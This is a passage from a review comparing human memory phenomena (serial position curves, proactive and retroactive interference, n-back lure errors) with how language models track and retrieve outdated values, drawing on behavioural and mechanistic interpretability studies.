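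Using a shorter list of ten facts, Janik varied the amount of meaningless filler by repeating "Humpty Dumpty". Accuracy was very low with little filler, rose until there were about ten repetitions, and then slowly declined. People do best when tested immediately, so they show no such initial rise. Accuracy fell much further, and recency disappeared, when the filler gave the occupations of the same ten people, even though these new facts did not contradict the old ones. In Glanzer and Cunitz's experiment, counting was enough to remove recency, although numbers have little in common with the words on the list.

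Mamba models match the human result more closely. Mamba has no attention and summarises everything it has read in an internal state of fixed size, so it cannot go back to the text. Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, gave Falcon Mamba 7B lists of statements such as "Mike likes Sara" and found a U-shaped curve. Adding random tokens before the question lowered accuracy at every position, but most for recent items. It makes sense that a filled delay would have a more human-like effect on a model that has to store what it reads, though Janik's and Airlangga's tests used different filler and are not directly comparable.

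Cao and colleagues' test of a filled delay is uninformative because GPT-4.1 recognised every studied word both immediately and after solving arithmetic problems. It also recognised every word at each position of 12-word lists, so its scores could not show a serial position curve. Human recognition curves are also fairly flat.

None of these studies includes an equivalent of Bjork and Whitten's experiment, which would put filler between all the items as well as before the question. That manipulation caused the most trouble for the two-store theory. ALiBi, one type of position encoding, allows a prediction because it lowers an attention score by a fixed amount *m* for each token of distance. If two items are otherwise equal and *g* tokens apart, the later one receives e<sup>*mg*</sup> times as much attention. Filler at the end increases both distances equally and leaves this ratio unchanged,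 while filler between the items increases it. A single attention head of this kind would therefore still favour later items after a filled delay, when people no longer do. The filler could still draw attention away from the whole list.

Slower presentation has no exact equivalent, because a transformer passes every token through the same number of layers. Janik came closest by adding details to some facts, such as that Paul's guitar is electric and he plays it in a garage band. This raised accuracy for those facts, but the details were at positions 5, 10 and 15 of 19, so the test can't show whether extra information helps early and middle items more than the last ones, as extra time does in people.

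Primacy in people depends heavily on rehearsal, and it shrinks when they rehearse only the current word. Models do not rehearse the lists they read. A transformer does reuse early tokens, because every later position can draw on them, but this happens automatically and the model cannot stop it. Researchers have instead intervened on models' internal components. Disrupting attention sinks removed primacy in Salvatore and colleagues' small models but left running-span performance intact. In Falcon Mamba, Airlangga and colleagues found channels that retained early input for a long time. Blocking early information from these channels sharply reduced recall of the first item, while blocking it from the same number of random channels had little effect.

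Interventions can change the two ends of the curve separately in models, as in people, but they act on different causes. The same curve also appears in both transformers and Mamba, which work very differently. A U-shaped curve alone is therefore poor evidence that a system remembers as people do.

### Free recall and question answering

Liu and colleagues compare their curve with Murdock's, but their models did a different task. In free recall, people must produce many words without a cue, and each word they report can interfere with the next. The models gave one answer to a specific question about one passage. They also started afresh for every question, so the order of answers could not affect the result.

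Cued recall is the human task closer to the model's, and it usually shows weak primacy. GPT-3.5-Turbo did 12.6 points better when the answer was in the first passage than when it was in the last. A person tested with cues immediately after a list would probably do better on the last items than the first. The model's curve therefore most resembles the human curve when the two tasks differ, so rehearsal or a short-term store is unlikely to explain the model's curve.

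If researchers asked a capable model to repeat a list in any order, as in Murdock's experiment, it might copy every word from its context window and score 100%. Where it starts and which word it produces next would then be more informative than its accuracy. In Salvatore and colleagues' Llama model, only the starting points showed the effect of training on both tasks.

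## Interference between old and new information

A model that answers "visual" after the user has switched to reading gives a value that used to be right. People do the same when they recite an old phone number. Psychologists call this proactive interference, in which older information impairs recall of newer information. The reverse is called retroactive interference.

### The AB–AC design

Researchers measure retroactive and proactive interference with pairs of words. People study one list that pairs a cue, A, with a response, B, and then another list that pairs the same cue with a new response, C. *The Mechanisms Underlying Interference and Inhibition* gives "house–rent" followed by "house–lease" as an example. Asking for "rent" tests for retroactive interference, and asking for "lease" tests for proactive interference. Control cues appear in only one list, so the difference in recall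 between them and the repeated cues shows how much the competing response impairs memory.

Which kind of interference is stronger depends on when people are tested. In *Test delay and change awareness moderate retroactive and proactive memory effects*, Cox, Kelley and colleagues (2026) gave people pairs such as "fruit–juice" and later "fruit–apple". On an immediate test, people recalled fewer first-list responses for repeated cues than for control cues. This retroactive interference had disappeared a day later. When asked to recall the second list, people wrongly gave first-list responses more often after a day than immediately, but their correct answers showed no reliable proactive interference at either delay.

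Older experiments that Cox and colleagues review show the same shift. One explanation is that memories of both lists fade quickly at first and more slowly later, so the newer list loses its advantage with time, much as the last words of a single list do after a delay filled with another task.

Earlier learning can also make new information harder to remember, an effect called proactive interference. In 1957, Benton Underwood compared published experiments in which people recalled a list after a day. People who had learned no other lists forgot about a quarter of it, while people who had learned about 20 earlier lists forgot about three-quarters. Underwood concluded that proactive interference caused much of the forgetting that psychologists had attributed to other factors.

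### Build-up and release

Proactive interference can also build up within minutes. In a standard task from the 1950s, people see three consonants, count backwards for up to 18 seconds so that they can't rehearse, and then try to recall the consonants. They do much worse after longer counts. In 1962, Geoffrey Keppel and Underwood showed that this steep forgetting appeared only on later trials, when earlier consonants could compete with the current ones. On the first trial, people forgot almost nothing, even after 18 seconds. Before this study, the effect of longer counts had looked like evidence that unrehearsed memories simply fade.

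Delos Wickens and colleagues found that changing the category of the items can undo the build-up of proactive interference. People who had to remember fruits on several trials in a row did worse each time. If the next trial used professions, their recall recovered sharply, whereas people who received more fruits continued to do badly. Psychologists call this recovery "release from proactive interference."

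The recovery can happen during recall. Gardiner, Craik and Birtwistle reported in 1972 that people did not notice a switch from garden flowers to wild flowers and did not recover. Others, who were told of the switch only when it was time to recall the words, did recover. The hint could not have changed how they stored the words, so it must have helped them select the right ones.

### Removing outdated bindings

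People also seem able to remove outdated information from working memory. In *Updating of working memory*, Oberauer and Vockenberg (2009) had people remember several letters or patterns, each in its own location, and replace them with new ones up to 20 times per trial. People updated a location faster when the new item had been there before than when it had been somewhere else, so some trace of the old link between item and location had survived. But these traces did little harm. With one exception, people did not slow down over successive updates, and they recalled the final items as well after many updates as after few.

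Researchers later tried to isolate the removal of old information. *Interference control in working memory* describes a task in which people remember three items, each shown in its own frame. A frame turns red to show that its item is about to change, and the new item appears 0.2 or 1.5 seconds later. People can use the longer interval to discard the old item. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Oberauer (2013), in *Removal of Information from Working Memory*, found that after the longer interval people updated their memory faster once the new item appeared.

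Removal should also free up capacity. *Removing information from working memory with a delay* describes a study in which people saw six words, each followed by a cue to remember or forget it. The discarded words became harder to access, and people remembered the others better. When the cue to forget came later, people could still remove the words, but this no longer helped them remember the rest.

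*Working memory updating for free items and for item-to-context bindings* proposes that attending to a new item automatically updates memory for items, but that updating the link between an item and its context takes deliberate effort. If so, keeping track of who currently has a key is harder than keeping the latest word in mind.

People can also prevent old associations from interfering. *Working Memory and Attention* describes an experiment in which people learned colours for 120 everyday objects and then had to remember three coloured objects at a time. The learned colours improved memory when they matched the new ones and did not impair it when they conflicted.

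### Repeated updates in language models

*Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) adapted the AB–AC design for language models. A model reads a stream of pairs such as "visual art: Pollock" and "landform: plain". The stream gives each of 46 keys between 3 and 400 values, in random order. The model must then report the last value of every key. The largest version contains 18,400 pairs.

Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, so going from 5 to 10 updates lowered it by about as many percentage points as going from 200 to 400. With 400 updates per key, all but one of the medium-sized models scored 0%, while the largest models scored well above that. At low and moderate loads, most wrong answers were earlier values of the right key.

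More updates also make the text longer, so Wang and Sun ran a version with a fixed length. Every key received the same number of values, either 125 or 350, and only the number of keys in the question changed. Even with at least 124 old values per key, Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect when it had to report two keys, but it scored below 5% when it had to report all 46. Neither the length of the text nor the number of old values per key can explain this drop, because both were constant. The failure at 46 keys therefore comes partly from having to find many answers at once.

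Wang and Sun also inserted instructions such as "forget all the previous updates to visual art" late in the stream. With 100 updates, these instructions raised accuracy by less than 10 percentage points. The wrong answers then clustered on values that came just before the instruction, as if the instruction had drawn attention to them.

Making the earlier updates look like part of a finished conversation worked better. The researchers inserted a question about the current values, an invented answer from the assistant and a new user message with the remaining updates. Gemini 2.0 Flash then handled 150 updates as well as it had handled 30 to 45 before. This may work because chat training teaches models to treat an answered question as finished.

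Wang and Sun contrast these results with human performance, which they say levels off as updates accumulate. They describe this as a comparison on the same task but report no human participants or scores. Their evidence for the plateau is Oberauer and Vockenberg's study, in which people tracked only a few items through at most 20 updates. Nobody has shown that a person could follow 46 keys through hundreds of updates without notes. Oberauer and Vockenberg's results also suggest that people keep traces of replaced bindings, so they do not support a simple contrast between people who erase old information and models that can't.

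### Do models reverse the human pattern?

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, tested both directions of interference. Their models read streams with 46 categories and up to 300 values per category, and had to report either the first value or the latest one. For the 39 models with complete results, average accuracy was as follows:

| Values per category | First value | Latest value |
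|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 94% |
| 300 | 25% | 3% |

Chattaraj and Raj summarised each model's accuracy across all loads in two scores, one for first values and one for latest values, each with a maximum of about 188. All 39 models scored higher on first values, so proactive interference was worse than retroactive interference. The gap varied widely, from 178 against 170 for Claude 4.5 Opus to 186 against 22 for o1.

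The design may favour first values. Each stream seems to open with one value for every category, which would put all 46 first values in the first 46 lines. The updates then come in mixed order. If that order is random, a model has to go back about 200 lines from the end, on average, to find the latest value of every category, skipping many outdated values on the way. This would make the latest values harder to find, even for a system that has no trouble with interference.

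Some of the scores also seem to reflect missing answers more than interference. A model would score 22 if it were always right with three values per category and always wrong with ten or more. It would be odd for o1 to do this badly when it found the first of 300 values every time. Across all the models, 42.5% of the errors on latest values were replies that gave no value. Wang and Sun could not test reasoning models beyond about 100 updates because the models used up their output limit while reasoning, and something similar may have happened here.

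Chattaraj and Raj argue that the two kinds of interference have different mechanisms, partly because the errors differ:

| Error | Asked for first value | Asked for latest value |
|---|---|---|
| No value given | 50.8% | 42.5% |
| Another value from the right category | 46.0% | 56.1% |
| Value from another category | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Value that never appeared | 0.9% | 0.2% |

The remaining errors were near matches. Both questions mostly produced the same two kinds of error, so the difference is one of degree. It is more informative that models rarely answered with values from other categories. They almost always kept track of which category a value belonged to but lost track of when it applied.

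People do not always show the reverse pattern, in which retroactive interference is stronger than proactive interference. Chattaraj and Raj recruited no human participants and base their claim about people on earlier studies, including Underwood's 1957 article, even though that article stressed proactive interference. They acknowledge that the human ordering depends on the task and on prior learning, and experiments by Cox and colleagues show that it also depends on delay. In *Encoding contexts are incidentally reinstated during competitive retrieval*, 30 people who learned overlapping word pairs showed proactive interference but no retroactive interference.

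Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *M³Eval*, tested people and models on the same material. They joined two similar videos and asked multiple-choice questions about one of them, the target, which came either first or last. People answered 95% of questions correctly when the target came last and 75% when it came first, so retroactive interference was stronger than proactive interference. Of the nine AI systems, five did worse when the target came first and four when it came last. Most of the differences were small, and several systems scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. The percentages are consistent with a test of 55 questions, so even Gemini 3.1 Pro's nine-point gap would be a difference of only five questions.

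People seem more prone to retroactive interference on an immediate test. But the models' uniform bias toward first values has appeared only with Chattaraj and Raj's streams, and may not hold for other material.

### Why an old value can win

Guo and colleagues looked inside models to see what happens when a model reports an old value instead of the current one. They began with a simpler test than Wang and Sun's, with only one variable to report. They added unrelated lines to keep the text at a fixed length while they changed the number of old values. In 80-line texts, Qwen2.5-7B was right 70% of the time with two old values and 38% with eight. In 20-line texts, it scored 91% and 51%. Longer texts therefore made the problem worse, but length alone caused few errors, since the model was nearly perfect on texts of the same length without old values. Of its 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values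 of the variable it had to report.

As described earlier, a linear probe could usually read the current value from the model's activations even when the model gave an old one. Guo and colleagues therefore see the error as a failure of selection, and they use a very simple transformer to explain it. The model copies one of the candidate values, and the chance of copying each one equals its attention weight. Suppose *k* old values all have the same attention score and the current value's score is higher by Δ. The chance of copying the current value is then 1 / (1 + *k*e<sup>−Δ</sup>), which gives these probabilities:

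| Old values | Δ = 2 | Δ = 5 | Δ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 99% | over 99% |
| 4 | 65% | 97% | over 99% |
| 16 | 32% | 90% | over 99% |
| 64 | 10% | 70% | over 99% |
| 256 | 3% | 37% | 99% |

When its lead is small, the current value can have the highest score and still be outweighed by the old values combined. Each column follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of *k*, with a nearly straight middle that resembles the decline Wang and Sun found. In the table, a large enough lead makes hundreds of old values harmless, so this decline isn't inevitable.

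Psychologists use similar formulas for people, in which the memories attached to a cue compete in proportion to their strength. Removing an outdated binding would take it out of the competition, but a transformer can't do this while the old text remains in its input. Because it reads in one direction, it also can't go back and mark the old value as outdated. It can still give the old value a score so low that its weight is close to zero, so *Learning to Forget* (2026) goes too far when it argues from these limits that standard attention has no mechanism for selective inhibition. Developers can delete old values from an external memory, although *StaleBench* (2026) shows that outdated entries can survive there too.

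### Evidence from inside the models

An attention score measures how well a query vector at the current position matches a key vector at an earlier one. Guo and colleagues took 120 prompts on which Qwen had failed and produced versions on which it succeeded by renaming the variables in the earlier assignments, keeping the values and their positions the same. They then copied activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying the keys of the old assignments closed 49% of the gap between the two runs in how strongly the model favoured the current value, while copying the key of the current assignment made the answer worse. The failures therefore came mainly from old assignments that matched the question too well.

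Guo and colleagues compare the effect of variable names to Wickens's release from proactive interference. The comparison is loose, because Wickens changed the kind of word people had to remember, while the new variable names left the values unchanged. Giving each old value its own cue is closer to the control pairs in the AB–AC design.

The evidence about attention is weaker for other models. In Qwen, after adjusting for length, the share of attention on old values was 19 percentage points higher for failures than for correct answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was only about one point and could be zero.

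Text after an update can also make a model return to an old value. Guo and colleagues studied 121 old-value errors in Pythia-160M, a very small model. In 39 cases the model already favoured the old value right after the update, and in the other 82 it did so only after reading further text. Correcting the current value's key prevented 93% of the errors if the question came immediately, but only 9% if the rest of the conversation came first. The rest of the conversation mentioned the old value again, which probably contributed to the lower rate.

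*Lost with a Map* reports a similar shift in eight larger models. The researchers blocked attention to the place where the user had stated each value and measured how much each model's preference changed. Right after an update, all eight models depended more on the new statement than the old one. Four turns later, this difference had disappeared in four models, and the other four depended more on the old statement. This looks like the human pattern, in which old responses intrude more after a delay. The causes probably differ, because the explanation for people relies on memories fading with time, and the text a model reads doesn't fade.

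### Redirecting attention

If models answer with old values because those values receive too much attention, shifting attention to the current value should correct the answer. Guo and colleagues added an amount β to the current value's attention scores in selected heads and subtracted β from those of the old values. This multiplies the current value's odds by e<sup>2β</sup>. For example, if the current value's score is 2 higher than that of each of eight old values, β = 1 would raise its probability from 48% to 87%.

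Adjusting β for each input in five models from four families corrected about 90% of the old-value errors and preserved at least 98% of the answers that were already right. Shifting attention between random positions, or in random heads, did not produce comparable gains. A fixed β corrected far fewer errors, 208 of 487 in Qwen2.5-7B and 13 of 491 in Qwen2.5-14B.

This is good evidence that attention controls the answer in these models, but it isn't a general remedy, because a program first had to work out which value was current, using the known wording of the dialogues. The program could simply have told the model that value, and Guo and colleagues also tried this by adding a reminder before the question. The reminder worked better than redirecting attention in the Qwen and Mistral models and worse in the Llama and Gemma models. Some models still gave an old value even after reading the right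 answer just before the question.

### Which old value comes back

The studies disagree about which of the old values models tend to give. Guo and colleagues found a strong preference for the most recent one. With two old values, Qwen2.5-7B gave the more recent one in all 54 of its old-value errors. With eight, it gave the most recent one in 72 of 164, compared with about 20 expected by chance. The larger models they tested had the same tendency, and in all seven of its errors with 64 old values, GPT-4o gave one of the last two.

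Chattaraj and Raj found the opposite at the same low load. With three values per category, two of them old, the wrong answers came mostly from the beginning of the stream. As the number of values grew, the average position of the wrong answers moved to the middle, which random choice among the old values would also produce. Wang and Sun's results fall between these two findings. With few updates, the wrong answers were values from just before the final one, but as updates increased, the errors spread to much earlier values, including the first few, and some models began to give values that had never appeared.

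Differences between the tasks could explain much of this. Guo and colleagues asked about one variable surrounded by unrelated lines, so a model may have found roughly the right place in the text but retrieved the previous assignment. In the other two studies, models had to track 46 interleaved categories, and the beginning of the stream may have been easier to find than the end. The studies also used different models, and no one has run the same models on both tasks.

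Repeating an old value has a clearer effect. In Guo and colleagues' preference dialogues, when the user mentioned an old value again near the end, at least 94% of the old-value errors gave that value. Some of these answers were reasonable, because the user said "I am still thinking about" the old choice, which could signal a change of mind. In a stricter test, the user explicitly said that the old choice no longer applied. Moving this remark closer to the question still raised Qwen's rate of old-value errors from 15% to 37%, while GPT-4o made no such errors in either position.

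### Whether larger models do better

Wang and Sun found that larger models resisted proactive interference better and that context window length made no difference. Chattaraj and Raj found that model size predicted recall of first values (49% of the variation explained) but not of latest values (6%). They conclude that proactive interference is a limit of the architecture that extra parameters do not remove.

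The study's size estimates are too unreliable to rule out an effect of model size. Developers don't publish the sizes of most closed models, and the study lists GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano at 2.5 trillion parameters each, although their scores for latest values were 99, 109 and 21. Treating a nano model as one of the largest in the sample would hide a real effect of size.

The Llama models give a cleaner comparison because Meta publishes their sizes. In Chattaraj and Raj's own results, scores for latest values rise from 1 for the 1-billion-parameter model to 17 at 3 billion, 57 at 8 billion and 87 for Llama-3.1-70B, then fall back to 57 at 405 billion. Size seems to help up to a point, after which other differences matter more.

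Other evidence also suggests that larger models do better. *Lost with a Map* tested models on pairs of dialogues that contained the same two values and differed only in a final cue about which one applied. Qwen-7B got both dialogues right in 3% of pairs, and Llama-70B in 72%. In Guo and colleagues' tests, models with about 70 billion parameters could handle more old values than Qwen2.5-7B could, but they still made errors when there were 64.

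### Simple updates and dependent updates

Some newer reasoning models can now handle the simple form of the problem. Guo and colleagues wrote 36 long conversations in which one identifier had 256 old values and a later message explicitly marked one of them as obsolete. GPT-4o gave an old value in 32 of the conversations, even when it could reason briefly first. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all 36 correctly, and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 34 correctly.

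GPT-5's perfect score here seems to conflict with its mediocre score for latest values in Chattaraj and Raj's test. The number of answers required per reply probably explains much of the difference. Guo and colleagues asked for one value at a time, whereas Chattaraj and Raj's procedure implies that models reported many categories in a single reply. The collapse in Llama 4 Maverick's performance from two keys to 46 keys is consistent with this explanation.

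Stronger models still fail when each update depends on the ones before it. In the warehouse and software-release logs mentioned at the start, 16 items move among 16 slots. Each of the 2,048 operations swaps the contents of two to four slots, but only if it is marked as committed and belongs to the production branch. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly named the item in a given slot for 9 of the 40 logs, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so for 18.

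Guo and colleagues note that all 13 of the wrong answers Opus completed named an item that had been in the slot before. This is weak evidence of interference from old values, because after hundreds of swaps almost every item will have passed through almost every slot, and nearly any wrong answer would fit that description. Opus's written reasoning suggests a different cause. In one log, it traced the item backwards correctly through 210 moves and then chose the wrong slot at the next one, which made the rest of the trace wrong.

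Making one error in a long chain of steps is a different failure from choosing an outdated value that is still visible in the context, and it needs a different remedy. GPT-5.6 Sol got none of four trial logs right when working from the full history. When the researchers inserted an accurate list of the slots' contents before the last 512 operations, it got all four right, even though the whole earlier log was still there.

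## Whether shared errors mean a shared mechanism

When people and models make similar mistakes, it is tempting to explain both in the same way. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People and models make the same errors under the same conditions.
2. A known cause produces those errors in people.
3. Therefore, the same cause produces them in models.

Shared errors imply a shared mechanism only if nothing else could produce the same errors in a model. The U-shaped serial position curve doesn't meet this condition, because transformers and Mamba both show it despite their different designs. The n-back task is a better test, because people and models both make a distinctive error on it and researchers have looked for the cause inside models.

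### The n-back task

In the n-back task, a person judges whether each letter in a series matches the one *n* places earlier. This 2-back sequence contains two lures:

| Place | Letter | Letter two back | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | K | none | no match |
| 2 | T | none | no match |
| 3 | K | K | match |
| 4 | M | T | no match |
| 5 | T | K | no match (lure: T was three back) |
| 6 | P | M | no match |
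| 7 | P | T | no match (lure: P was one back) |

The M at place 4 is easy to reject because no M has appeared before. The T at place 5 is harder to reject because the person must know both that a T appeared earlier and where it appeared. Someone who answers "match" to this T has remembered the letter but linked it to the wrong place, which is a kind of binding error.

Non-matches usually outnumber matches, so a person could score well by always answering "no match". Researchers therefore measure sensitivity, or d′:

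d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of matches that a person calls matches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-matches that they call matches. The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. For a hit rate of 81% and a false-alarm rate of 23%, the difference between the two z values is 0.88 − (−0.74), or about 1.6. Guessing gives a difference of 0, however strongly the person favours one answer.

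### Whether models make the same errors

Gong tested 15 open models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt contained an instruction, three solved sequences and a test sequence of 24 letters. The prompt showed the correct answers to all earlier letters, so a model could not build on its own mistakes. Sensitivity fell as *n* grew:

| *n* | Median d′ of the 15 models | d′ of the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B |
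|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.57 | 4.28 |
| 2 | 1.93 | 2.42 |
| 3 | 1.40 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 1.29 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 1.41 |
| 6 | 0.52 | 1.15 |

At *n* = 2, the models wrongly reported a match on a median of 79% of nearby lures, against 4% of other non-matches. *Does Extreme Language Control Training Improve Cognitive Control?* notes, in describing its 2-back task, that lures also make people slower and less accurate. The models resemble people in which letters cause errors and in the effect of *n*, but Gong did not test people, so the resemblance does not extend to exact error rates.

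A falling curve can also come from a model doing the wrong task. Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, found that weaker models often did 1-back when told to do 2-back. Gong checked for this by finding which distance best explained each model's answers. That distance differed from the instructed one in only 14 of 90 cases, all in small models at *n* = 4 or more.

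Other experiments fail this check. In *Can Vision Replace Text in Working Memory?*, Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had models follow an X that moved around a grid. Sensitivity fell sharply from 1-back to 3-back, much as it does in people. But whatever the instruction, the two Qwen models' preference for "match" best tracked whether the X was where it had been one step earlier. The decline looked human even though the models were not making the comparison the task is meant to measure.

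The first premise therefore holds for letter n-back in Gong's models, but not for every memory task. For instance, all 39 models that Chattaraj and Raj compared recalled first values better than latest ones, which people do not consistently do.

### What causes lure errors in people

The second premise is less secure. According to one common explanation, a recent letter feels familiar, which favours the answer "match", and the person must recollect its exact place to overrule that feeling. *Irrelevant Features of a Stimulus Can Either Facilitate or Disrupt Performance* reports that people with higher fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems, lost less accuracy on lures. It attributes this to better control of attention when familiarity and recollection disagree. *N-back task revisited* cites brain-imaging research that links handling these conflicts to several regions,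 including the inferior frontal gyrus and the anterior cingulate cortex.

These findings suggest that lures demand mental control, but they don't show what goes wrong on a particular trial. People could make more errors on lures because they lose track of an earlier letter's position, compare the current letter with the wrong earlier one, or make the right comparison but still trust the feeling of familiarity.

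Psychologists have a similar disagreement about proactive interference. *Working Memory Capacity as a Determinant of Proactive Interference and Auditory Distraction* compares explanations based on attention with those based on binding. In its task, people sometimes see two blocks of words and must remember only the second. If both blocks contain a word from the same category, people asked for the category member recall the right word less often and the one from the first block more often. They may be failing to control their attention, or they may have linked the words too weakly to their blocks.

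It is also unclear how well the n-back task measures working memory in general. *A Latent Factor Analysis of Working Memory Measures Using Large-Scale Data* notes that n-back scores have correlated only weakly with scores on other working-memory tasks, although studies that combine several measures have found a closer relationship.

The "known cause" in the second premise is therefore a broad family of theories. They share the idea that earlier items are still available but compete when a person tries to use one.

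### Two explanations for models

Gong and Zhang (2024), in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, proposed that models fail because their attention is imprecise. For each value of *n*, they trained 50 transformers with one layer and one attention head on the *n*-back task. During training, attention gradually concentrated on the letter *n* places back, and accuracy rose with it. Models trained on larger values of *n* spread their attention more widely and were less accurate.

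Imprecise attention could cause lure errors. Suppose a head scores the target, the letter *n* places back, 1 point higher than each of its two neighbours, and scores all other letters low enough to ignore. The target receives 58% of the attention and each neighbour 21%. If a neighbour happens to match the current letter, some evidence for a match reaches the answer. Sharpening the attention should reduce these errors. Dividing all the scores by 0.67 widens the target's lead to 1.5 points and raises its share to 69%.

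In *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*, Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026) proposed a different cause. They found that pretrained models store several items in overlapping representations, so a model must suppress irrelevant content to isolate the item it needs. Suppressing information about the items' content improved performance. If they are right, a model could attend to the right letter and still answer wrongly because traces of other letters affect its decision.

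The two explanations predict the same wrong answers, but make different predictions about where the model attends during an error and which change to the model would correct it.

### Looking inside the errors

Gong's 2026 study tested the two explanations against each other. It identified the attention heads that mattered most for the task and measured where the top five attended. On misses ("no match" answers to true matches), attention was off target in a median of only 16% of cases at *n* = 2, 7% at *n* = 3 and 8% at *n* = 4. In most of the remaining cases, the heads' output already pointed to the wrong answer. In the others, 27% to 43% of all misses, it pointed to the right answer, which later layers then lost.

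This is evidence against imprecise attention, but it is weaker than the percentages suggest. Gong counted attention as on target if the target received at least as much as either neighbour, so attention could be spread considerably and still count. The heads also seem to attend to earlier occurrences of the current letter, rather than to whatever letter is *n* places back. When the model correctly answered "no match", they were on target only about 25% of the time. On a true match, a head that attends to the same letter will reach the target even if distance has no effect on its attention.

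When a lure caused a model to err, a neighbouring letter received more attention than the target in 91% to 96% of cases. In the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, attention was also off target on 68% of misses at *n* = 2 and 51% at *n* = 3. However, this model spreads the task over more heads, so the top five heads may not show where it gets most of its information.

The models' activations contained the information needed to reject the lures. Gong trained linear probes to distinguish matches from lures, then measured how often the probes and the models' own outputs ranked a random match above a random lure, where 50% is chance. At *n* = 2, the models' outputs scored a median of 63%, while the best probes scored almost 100%. When the models mistook a lure for a match, the probes still identified it as a lure in a median of 95% of cases at *n* = 2 and 86% at *n* = 3. The information was clearest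 in the middle layers and weakened towards the output. A loss of position information therefore can't explain most of these errors.

Gong then changed the models' activations at *n* = 2, 3 and 4. To reduce interference, the study found the directions in the activations that encode which letter an item is. It removed half of this information from every earlier letter except the target, at every layer. The median changes over 43 combinations of model and *n* were as follows:

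| Change to the model | Change in d′ |
|---|---|
| Disable the ten most important heads | −0.93 |
| Disable ten random heads in the same layers | 0.00 |
| Sharpen the three most important heads | +0.05 |
| Weaken the letter content of non-target items | +0.60 |
| Weaken a random part of the activations of the same size | −0.03 |

Weakening the other letters helped in 42 of the 43 combinations. At *n* = 2 and 3, it lowered the median false-alarm rate from 23% to 9%, while the median hit rate went from 81% to 83%, which corresponds to a rise in d′ from about 1.6 to 2.3. In Qwen2.5-14B at *n* = 3, d′ rose from 1.60 to 3.38, above the model's unaided score at *n* = 2.

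These results are strong evidence that the content of other letters causes many of the errors. They don't show that this content causes errors only after attention has found the target, because weakening a lure's letter at every layer also makes it harder for attention to match that letter. The comparison with sharpening is also uneven, because weakening the other letters required knowing which letter was the target and sharpening did not.

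### Why two layers can solve the task

Gong and Zhang's one-layer model has a weakness that most transformers don't share. Its output is a weighted average of the letters it attends to, and an average is a poor way to tell whether two letters match. Suppose there are only two letters, A and B, represented by 1 and −1. Averaging two As gives 1, two Bs give −1, and one of each gives 0. The model would have to answer "match" for 1 and −1 but "no match" for 0, which a single threshold can't do.

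The one-layer model can therefore detect a match only by attending differently when letters match. Gong tested this by fixing trained models' attention on exactly the two letters they needed to compare, and d′ fell almost to zero.

In a two-layer model, the first layer copies the letter from *n* places earlier into the vector at the current position, where the residual stream also preserves the current letter. The second layer compares the two letters. Increasing *n* changes only how far the first layer must copy the letter.

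Gong's two-layer models worked as this reasoning predicts. Their d′ was between 6.4 and 7.2 at every *n* from 1 to 6 with one common type of position encoding, while d′ in the one-layer models fell from 2.67 to 2.15. One two-layer model learned all six versions of the task and did even better. Models with ALiBi encoding failed at every *n*. ALiBi gives nearer tokens more weight, so a single head cannot attend more to a letter two places back than to an identical letter one place back.

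Xiong and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer to solve working-memory tasks perfectly. Gong and Zhang had suggested that capacity limits are inherent to transformers, partly because accuracy fell slightly with *n* even in their larger versions, most of which scored above 95%. Xiong and colleagues' result shows that the architecture does not force accuracy to decline, at least up to *n* = 6, so the limit in pretrained models must come from what they learned.

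It is still unknown why ordinary training produces this limit. A small transformer trained only on n-back can devote all its activations to 20 letters and one comparison. A language model uses the same activations for many purposes, which may cause more overlap between items. If so, interference could be a side effect of being general-purpose, but the experiments with small transformers do not test this idea.

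Gong's experiments with older network designs also show why a falling curve is weak evidence for any particular cause. An LSTM reads one letter at a time and keeps only a summary of fixed size. As *n* rose to 6, its d′ fell from 8.2 to 1.8 with a summary of 32 numbers but stayed at 7.9 or above with 512. The smaller LSTM probably declines because it runs out of storage, but that cannot explain a decline in a transformer that still has the whole sequence in its input.

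### Lures and old values

Gong's results seem to conflict with those of Guo and colleagues, who found that models output old values because attention favours them, and that redirecting attention corrects most of these errors. Differences between the models can't explain the apparent conflict, since both studies examined Pythia-160M and Qwen2.5-7B.

Separating misses from lure errors resolves part of the conflict. An old value resembles a lure because it belongs to the right variable but the wrong time. In both cases, attention tends to favour the competitor. Gong's evidence that attention finds the target comes from misses, in which the correct letter is also the one that matches.

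The two studies also changed attention in different ways. Sharpening strengthens a head's existing preference. If a lure scores 1 point higher than the target, it receives 73% of the attention they share, and dividing the scores by 0.67 raises this to 82%. Redirecting attention uses knowledge of the right answer. Adding 1 to the target's score and subtracting 1 from the lure's would give the target 73% instead. Attention could therefore cause an error that sharpening fails to correct or makes worse. Gong did not redirect attention to the known target, so it is unclear how many lure errors this would prevent.

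Interference can also work through attention, when the keys of old assignments match the question too well. In Pythia-160M, Guo and colleagues replaced selected inputs to a single head's key with those from a successful run. This closed 75% of the gap between failed and successful runs, compared with 6% for random inputs. Weakening the letter content of lures may help partly by reducing this match.

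The findings are compatible if similar items can interfere twice, first by attracting attention and then by affecting how the model uses what it has retrieved. Old-value errors seem to depend heavily on the first kind of interference. N-back errors must also involve the second, because on some misses the attention heads had already produced the right answer and later layers lost it.

### How far the evidence extends

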